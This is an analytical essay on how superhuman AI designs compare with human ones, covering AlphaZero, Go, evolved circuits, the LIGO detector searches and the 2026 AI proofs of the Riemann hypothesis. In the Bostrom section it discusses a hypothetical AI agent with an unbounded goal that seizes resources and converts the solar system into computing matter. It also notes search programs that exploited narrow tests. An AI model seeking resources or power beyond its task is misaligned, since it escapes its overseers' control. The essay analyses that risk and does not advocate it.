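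### Lessons for grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AlphaZero used concepts that people lack but could learn. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines.

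The researchers kept a candidate idea only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's internal activity on human games could describe those ideas as well as its activity on its own games could, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. At first they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its analysis of those puzzles, they found its move in 24 of 51 new ones. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

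In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them this way was new to the grandmaster.

The study suggests that people can probably learn some of these ideas, but it is too small to show much more. It had no comparison group that spent the same time on other positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the first set may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The grandmasters had found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves unaided, even though the researchers had selected the concepts for being unlike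 human play.

### How people played after AlphaGo

If habit was keeping people from good moves, they should have improved once a program showed them that unfamiliar moves could work. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move preferred by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It counted a move as novel if the move made the game differ from every earlier game in the records.

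The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which cut the gap to 0.09. Memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice and after move 20, by which point 99% of games had departed from all earlier ones.

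Go players probably improved because of new software. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to the software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had changed the pattern of opening moves only modestly and briefly. By contrast, players introduced a great many new openings in the early twentieth century, before computers. The two studies are compatible, because Beheim looked mainly at the first couple of moves and Shin's team looked at sequences of up to 60 moves.

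Beheim's history also shows how convention can limit a search. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move that had a respectable record of wins. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. Even allowing for symmetry, there are 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves of Go, so players who copy their best contemporaries leave nearly all of them untried.

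### Evolved circuits and antennas

Engineers were getting strange designs from much simpler programs long before AlphaGo. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The program could use 100 cells in the corner of a chip that software can rewire, but it had no clock to work with. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The program loaded 50 random circuits onto the chip one after another, scored each by how differently it responded to the two tones, and bred the next generation from the best with a few random changes. After a few thousand generations, it had a circuit that worked perfectly.

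An engineer would normally use a clock so that small differences in the speed of the components don't matter. Thompson's circuit relied on those differences. It used fewer than 40 of the 100 cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. The circuit was reliable only within a range of about 10°C, and it performed worse on a different part of the same chip.

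Thompson's program contained no knowledge of electronics and was far less intelligent than any engineer. The circuit was strange partly because Thompson tested every candidate on the same piece of silicon in the same room, so nothing penalised a design that would fail anywhere else. When he later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, evolution produced circuits that worked on all of them. He and his colleague Paul Layzell also worked out most of how the original circuit functioned, though not exactly how it kept time.

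In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. An evolutionary program had designed them by varying the lengths and angles of the wires, using a simulator to predict how well each antenna would send and receive. In tests, two evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional ones. When the mission's orbit changed, engineers evolved a new antenna in about a month. The simulator used ordinary equations, so explaining why the new antenna worked required no new physics. But there was no simple reason for each bend, unlike the coil of a conventional antenna.

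### Radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors

In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, Karahan and colleagues (2024) did something similar with the metal patterns on radio chips. Engineers normally start from a few regular shapes, such as coils, and adjust their sizes. Karahan's team allowed arbitrary patterns. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10¹²⁰ of them. The team trained a neural network to predict what each pattern would do, which is much faster than a full simulation. An algorithm could then search in minutes for a pattern with the required properties.

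The team built some of the chips, and they worked well. Their patterns look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said that humans "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He also said that the software sometimes makes faulty designs that people have to correct.

The most carefully measured hardware case comes from LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. LIGO sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compares the returning beams, because a passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors.

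Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, far too many to optimise one by one. The researchers instead simulated a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a program could turn the same grid into many different layouts by changing the settings. This reduced the problem to adjusting a few hundred numbers. The program, called Urania, started from thousands of mostly random settings and improved them in small steps. The search took 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

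For comparison, the team optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO, for each target. A design that beat this tuned version almost certainly had a different layout, although the optimiser may have missed Voyager's best settings. The comparison therefore gives a measure of strangeness that doesn't depend on taste. The paper's breakdown lists 59 designs that did better, but elsewhere it gives the total as 50. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that can pick up collisions 4.1 times as far away covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space, so it should observe about 69 times as many.

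Most of the layouts the team examined were unusual in that they fed light into each arm separately and combined it at the corner, rather than splitting one laser beam and sending half down each arm. But when the physicists analysed three of the designs, they found much that was familiar. The new arrangement responded to gravitational waves in the same way as LIGO's. One design reduced noise in much the same way as an earlier human proposal, and another extended a known effect in which the pressure of light makes a mirror behave as if it were on a spring.

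Nobody has built these detectors, and a simulation can leave out something important. Designs with short cavities and 10-gram mirrors turned out to have far too much noise from heat, so the team lengthened the cavities and optimised the designs again. When the simulation checked a design at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania often found useless detectors that were sensitive only at almost exactly those frequencies. Thompson's circuit was fitted to its test in much the same way.

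### Where the strangeness comes from

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the grandmaster study, suggests several reasons why AlphaZero plays differently from people. It never learned human rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early. It trained against an opponent as good as itself, so it gained nothing by setting traps that only a human would fall into. Its training did not reward quick wins. It can also calculate more than people can, so it can handle complicated positions where a human would play safe. Only the last reason is plainly a matter of greater ability, since the others would also apply to a weak self-taught program.

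Some of the strangeness in hardware comes from useless parts. An automatic clean-up usually removed most of the lasers from Urania's designs with little effect on their sensitivity, and most of Thompson's 100 cells did nothing. Evolution and gradual adjustment don't remove a useless part unless something rewards its removal. A more capable designer might make machines that look plainer to us, especially if it wanted them to be easy to repair. But some of the complexity was useful. When Krenn and colleagues simplified their neutron-star detector by hand, it lost half its sensitivity.

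Researchers could find out how much ability contributes by making one system steadily stronger, keeping its goal and method the same, and measuring how far its choices depart from human ones. None of these studies quite does this. The AlphaZero training records come closest, and they show movement both towards human ideas and away from them. Schut and colleagues had two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker, but they used the pair only to find positions where the two disagreed.

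*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) reports that ordinary chess programs were poor at predicting people's moves, even in weaker versions. A program with AlphaZero's design that had trained on human games did much better. Making a program weaker therefore doesn't make it play like a person, and much of the difference must come from how it learned.

A strange design is weak evidence that its designer was highly capable. Suppose that 60% of the successful designs from simple automated searches look strange to engineers. If 60% of those from very capable systems also look strange, strangeness doesn't help to tell the two apart. If 90% do, a successful design from a very capable system is still only 1.5 times as likely to look strange as one from a simple search.

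The hardware cases fit the forecasts that predict only function or performance. Thompson asked for a circuit that could distinguish two tones, and NASA asked for an antenna that met a specification. Both got what they asked for, in a form they could hardly have predicted. However, these engineers chose the function, and a superintelligence might choose its own.

### Explanations and selective reporting

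People can often explain a strange design eventually. Krenn and Champion write that AI programs have designed many physics experiments that laboratories later built, and that it usually takes weeks to understand how one works. In 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program that represents optics experiments as graphs and removes the unnecessary parts. Physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately. How hard a design is to understand therefore depends on how the program presents it as well as on how clever the design is.

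Krenn and Champion also argue that when a machine solves a problem that people couldn't, the solution must contain new ideas that people can learn from. This doesn't follow, because the machine may only have adjusted several hundred ordinary parts more thoroughly than any person would. Sengupta's radio chips may be an example, with no underlying idea simpler than the full pattern of metal.

Nobody knows what fraction of strange designs people can explain, because researchers don't randomly choose which ones to study. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari gave detailed accounts of three detectors, all among the best performers. Designs that are hard to explain are also less likely to make a satisfying paper.

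The same problem affects any estimate of how often AI designs are strange. AlphaGo made about 500 moves against Lee, and most people have heard of only one. The public collection of Urania's detectors contains only those that beat Voyager. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first released in 2018, is a well-known collection of odd results from simulated evolution, which Lehman and colleagues gathered by asking researchers for stories that had surprised them. If 1,000 teams run automated searches and 2% of them get something bizarre, researchers will hear 20 memorable stories and little about the other 980 searches. To get a fair estimate, engineers would have to rate every successful design from a search, mixed with human designs, without being told which were which.

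## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about the route a stronger system takes?

Nobody has built Urania's gravitational-wave detectors, so nobody can be sure that they would work. Mathematical proofs largely avoid this problem because every step is on record. Experts can check whether a proof is valid, and can also examine which ideas an AI system used and whether people already knew them. Many recent AI proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes each step of a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a few basic axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written kernels in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

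### Early results

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, mostly searches for mathematical objects, such as tight packings of shapes. A language model writes programs that construct candidates, the system scores the candidates, and the model varies the best programs. On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer 23 times, matched it 36 times and did neither on the other eight. If people had already found the best possible answer to a problem, any good enough search would match its score, perhaps with a different construction.

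A language model's solution to Erdős problem 1196 was less familiar. The problem, one of many left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The proof's strategy surprised specialists, which shows that they had been trying other strategies. But most of Erdős's questions have attracted only a handful of people, so there are usually plenty of untried strategies for a machine to find.

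The unit-distance problem was much better known. It asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. To disprove this, someone had to find arrangements with at least

*n*^(1 + δ)

such pairs for larger and larger *n*, where δ is some fixed number above zero. An OpenAI model did so in May 2026, which the newsletter Understanding AI calls the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem. The model took ideas from algebraic number theory, a field that seems far from dots on a page. The link wasn't entirely new, however. Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid, and counting the equal distances in a grid means counting the ways to write a number as the sum of two squares.

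OpenAI published ten more results in August. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers was among those who analysed them. One complaint was that an argument dated from 2016. A system that has read most of the mathematical literature may reuse an old argument or reinvent it, and it's often impossible to tell which from the finished proof.

In September, two teams reached similar results on the same day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations for fluids can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about such equations, that also includes a smooth outside force. The results resemble Ogburn and Thomas's simultaneous inventions, but the teams weren't isolated from each other. According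 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later wrote that he could tell from OpenAI's earlier work that the problem was about to be solved.

People talk most about the proofs that surprise them, as they do with strange hardware designs, so these cases may not be typical of the 706 results OpenAI released at once in October.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

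The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about a function that for numbers *s* above 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all those other points have real part 1/2. Their locations determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above θ, a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^θ.

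Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude, its AI model, to make a real attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the process it raised the share of these zeros proven to have real part 1/2 from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. It drew on decades of earlier research to do this.

On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros stay below some fixed boundary less than 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that the boundary was 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another. A boundary of 7/8 limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ to about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹², a billion times less.

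Some of the techniques came from earlier work by the mathematicians Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If he is right, the model succeeded largely by combining ideas people already had, and a better thinker could get much further than we have while still using ideas we would recognise.

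### Alpöge and Claude's proof

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Lean can confirm only that the code proves the theorem stated at the top of the file, so someone still had to check that this theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof.

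Keating's first impression was that this proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. But he was reacting within days to code that nobody had read in full. We also shouldn't attribute all the novelty to Claude, because Alpöge chose the direction of the work.

His starting point was a 1969 proof by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. It concerns a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. André Weil had already proved that hypothesis in the 1940s, but Stepanov's method was more elementary. In this setting the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system of size *p*. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution with multiplicity *m*, which roughly means that its first *m* − 1 derivatives are zero there as well. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most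 *d* zeros, counting each as often as its multiplicity, so the number of solutions *N* must satisfy

*N* ≤ *d* / *m*.

In simplified form, this limits how far the count can exceed its expected value to some constant times

*m* + *p* / *m*.

For *p* = 10,000, that is 1,010 if *m* is 10 or 1,000, but only 200 if *m* is 100. The best choice of *m* is the square root of *p*, which gives the square-root accuracy that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

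Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so mathematicians couldn't copy Stepanov's method directly. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces much of Alpöge's account of how the pair got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two different ideas that he had seen together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the right analogue of it. Those ideas led them to theta lifts, established transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. They chained many lifts together, each imitating an extra order of multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain should have √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*.

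This one line seems to have been startling but, in hindsight, natural. Alpöge thought it would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and wrote that there were tens of such moments. But he also asked what else the length could have been, and Stepanov's best multiplicity is also a square root.

So Alpöge chose the theorem, the old proof to build on, the toy problem and its analogue, while Claude worked out much of what followed. This division is approximate because it rests on his own account. He admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

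In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37, after AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. The proof was a similar shock, but no one told AlphaGo which part of the board to look at. A search that begins with Stepanov's proof is likely to find a similar one, and without human direction Claude might have found a stranger proof or none at all.

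### What readers have found in the code

Alpöge admitted on 23 November that he had been joking when he said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he agreed that the first version's code was full of unnecessary material, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the argument in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also made a more readable version with 300,000 lines. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore a bad guide to how complicated the idea is, much as the useless lasers in Urania's designs were a bad guide to how complicated the ideas behind them were.

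Much of the explanation of the argument comes from Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. He set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication (a special symmetry of some of these curves) and theta functions. Mathematicians were studying all of these in the nineteenth century, and Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper. The simplest case in Rubinstein's longer guide involves the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve that Carl Friedrich Gauss investigated in the 1790s.

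One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A whole number that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ and smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ has to be zero, and the proof relies on a much more elaborate conflict of this sort. Number theorists have used similar arguments for more than a century. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that early reviewers see a core idea in extending methods from the Weil conjectures to the whole numbers. These conjectures include the statement Stepanov reproved, and mathematicians had hoped for decades that someone would extend the methods this way.

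In December, Holtz isolated the last part of the argument in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), this part evaluates a certain weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. If an average of these values always stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a single zero in the wrong place would make the sum rise above it. Holtz needed only six pages and used only results that were in print before Alpöge's announcement, but she didn't show that the sum stays below the ceiling. For that she relied on the Lean proof, which uses the chain of theta lifts.

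Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. These readings favour a new connection, but they don't settle the matter, because the hardest part of the proof is also the least explained. Rubinstein's 265-page guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reduces the crucial inequality to thirteen statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. If Claude invented a new concept, it could well be in that part of the proof. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević finished in early December what it believes is the first account of the whole proof in article form, with a clearer logical structure than the code. All these readers relied heavily on AI systems, so human experts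 still have to judge how much of the proof is new.

On present evidence, the proof's outline was easier to predict than its details. A number theorist in 2025 could reasonably have guessed that the proof would imitate those in Stepanov's simpler setting, but hardly anyone would have guessed that it would use √*X* theta lifts. This resembles the difference between predicting what a machine does and predicting how it works, although Alpöge's choice of starting point helped make the outline predictable.

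### A second route, still unfinished

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Masullo's supporters released his unfinished 940-page draft. He was aiming at a theorem about a still wider family of functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes his plan to find a formula linking the positions of the zeros to arithmetical data and then deduce from it where the zeros can lie. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

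Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the approach completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, and thought it credible and without major gaps. Masullo said the draft was not ready to submit. About ninety people and their AI coding agents then translated it into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that by 30 November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be slips that are easy to fix. A more serious finding is that the whole claim rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the theorem.

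Masullo's draft is therefore not yet a second proof, so it can't show that a person and a machine reached the same theorem by different routes. It does show that a capable mathematician working alone chose a very different approach. If someone completes the draft, mathematicians will know that the route AI took first was not the only one open.

### Bostrom's scenario

The Riemann hypothesis was already famous among people who worry about AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined asking an AI agent to prove it. As Understanding AI recounts, the agent turns the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible.

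The actual proof took 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Even if the work had used a gigawatt throughout, about the output of a nuclear reactor, the total would equal the energy the Sun gives off in a hundred-billionth of a second. So the problem didn't need a solar system's worth of computers, and a system whose only goal was to get a proof soon would have done better to work on it right away than to dismantle planets first.

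But an agent might not have known this in advance. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and an agent that agreed could have decided that it needed far more hardware. An agent could reach the same conclusion about any open problem whose difficulty nobody can judge until someone solves it.

Bostrom's scenario is also mainly about goals, and the proof is much weaker evidence about those. Claude worked with a person who chose the problem and could stop when it was solved. When its earlier attempt failed, Claude produced a weaker theorem and did not try to acquire more resources. This is mildly reassuring about current systems, but it doesn't test an agent that cares only about the Riemann hypothesis.

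Such an agent might not stop even with a proof in hand, for the same reason that Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Six different kernels accepted the shortened proof when Rubinstein checked it. If each kernel would miss a given error one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that all six would miss it is 1 in 10¹⁸. A mathematician would be satisfied, but an agent with no other use for its resources would still gain a tiny amount of confidence from a seventh kernel. Finding a proof with few resources removes one reason to seize the solar system, but it doesn't affect the argument from an unlimited goal.

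### How far proofs resemble machines

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the opposite possibility, that skill at mathematics and coding won't extend far beyond them. A designer can test only some of a machine's properties by calculation, and *Hindustan Times* points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. A simulation of a material can be free of logical errors and still leave out whatever makes the real material crack.

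Mathematicians also know exactly what they want proved. The Riemann hypothesis meant the same thing in 2026 as in 1859, and a proof either establishes it or doesn't. Engineers have to weigh cost against strength, safety and speed, and may change the specification when they see what is possible. We can therefore infer little about how a system would make those compromises from its choice between two proofs.

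Waste also matters less in a first proof than in a machine. The 17-million-line version proves the theorem just as well as the 76,000-line one, so Claude could succeed without shortening it. A factory with more than 200 times as many parts as it needed would cost more to build and would probably break down more often. Competition and material shortages push builders towards simpler designs, while the search for a first proof lacks those pressures. The first proof a system finds may therefore look stranger than the machines it would build.

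Proofs can also use quantities too large for anyone to build. The argument uses a chain of 10¹² theta lifts to deal with the primes up to 10²⁴. Nobody has to carry out those lifts one by one, because a single proof can establish what all of them would do. An engineer whose design had a trillion stages in a row would have to build every stage and keep them all working.

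## How far can thinking replace experiment?

Claude could check its proof of the Riemann hypothesis entirely on a computer, but someone who designs a drug or a battery eventually has to make one and test it. How long that takes affects both when a superintelligence's technology would arrive and what kind it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think the wait would be short. On the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that working out advanced nanotechnology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve such problems.

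### Kelly's objection

Kelly wrote *Thinkism* (2008) on his blog, The Technium, in reply to a scenario popular among people who expected a sudden leap in machine intelligence. In the scenario, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold a few hours later. It then emails orders to several laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better nanotechnology. Kelly argued that nobody could learn how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. He said that collecting it would take experiments on living things, which grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

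The collider example is persuasive. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory didn't predict its mass, and physicists found it only in 2012, with a 27-kilometre collider. Later work has weakened the protein example. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many proteins' shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. But it could do this quickly because it had learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had spent half a century measuring.

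In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly added that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. This is true, but the omission is often harmless. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out nearly everything about the Moon except its mass and motion. However, nobody yet knows what a model of an ageing cell could safely leave out.

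Kelly also predicted that personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality would not arrive when superhuman AI did, and that people would slowly come to appreciate other benefits they hadn't foreseen. His argument supports the first prediction better than the second. A technology that needs decades of tests will come late, but that is no reason to think that whatever comes sooner will be a surprise.

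### Ways to need fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't produce technology a thousand times faster. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times quicker. They argue that a good enough thinker could also reduce the time spent on experiments. It might find the answer in old observations, or run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. It might also build something that works whichever theory is right. For example, engineers built early navigation satellites that could run with or without Einstein's correction to their clocks.

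Another suggestion is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If all 25 test a drug on mouse cells and the drug affects people differently from mice, the majority will be wrong.

Their main historical example is general relativity. They say Einstein's theory waited eight years for a test on new data, which is right only if we count from 1911, when he first predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight. That figure was half the correct one. He fixed it in 1915, and astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. The corrected dates help their case, since Einstein found his mistake before anyone could have shown it to him. But he also had existing data to work with, and the finished theory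 explained a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. For a question such as what makes human cells age, the decisive observation may not have been recorded yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as a model of how clever people remove bottlenecks, but it is also less encouraging than it looks. The project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, so it was only about 1.15 times as fast as expected. The researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, so their yearly output in that period must have been at least 5.5 times what it had been in the first eleven. Better methods made the work much faster, but developing them took most of the project.

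Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers adapt to how easily they can test. Programmers release software that half works and then fix it, while the builders of a space probe think everything through in advance because they get only one launch. The probe is a fair example of thought replacing trials, but it relies on physics that engineers understand very well. Drug designers also think hard in advance, yet about nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials fail.

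### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what would still hold them back. He names five limits:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
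- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can tell apart.
- Some systems are too complicated or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws are absolute.

He expects the first four to loosen with time. For example, an AI system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He guesses that such AI would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some fail the first time. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way around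 these bottlenecks, and nobody can be.

Part of Amodei's evidence is that important discoveries often came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Some of that delay came from a shortage of ideas, but some came from a shortage of experiments, because experimenters didn't show that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007.

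Amodei has since become more cautious about the near future without giving up the forecast. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said he didn't expect this compression of progress within two years, though it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. The next month he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around science. In September he again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale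 of shares, he said four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*. Because that video was made for investors, his admissions to STAT deserve more weight.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, measuring the starting conditions *a* times more accurately extends a useful forecast by

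*d* × log₂ *a*.

Errors in a weather forecast double roughly every day and a half. At that rate, measurements ten times as accurate add five days to the forecast, and measurements a thousand times as accurate add only fifteen. The real gains are smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold improvement in measurement would add up to five days, and that further improvements would soon stop helping.

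Better reasoning alone adds even less than this, because it improves the model without improving the measurements. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model to make forecasts that stayed useful for more than 30 days, which suggests that weather may be predictable further ahead than meteorologists thought. But they adjusted the starting conditions after they knew what the weather had been, which a real forecaster can't do.

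Chaos limits prediction much more than it limits control. A pilot can fly through turbulence without forecasting the gusts, by correcting course as each one hits. A superintelligence that couldn't predict how a tumour would evolve over five years might still cure the patient by testing the blood every week and changing the drugs. So we can predict that technology in chaotic fields will work by measuring and adjusting, instead of following a plan made in advance.

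### Faster thinking changes the order of inventions

The shopping trip is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | If thinking is 10,000 times faster |
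| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

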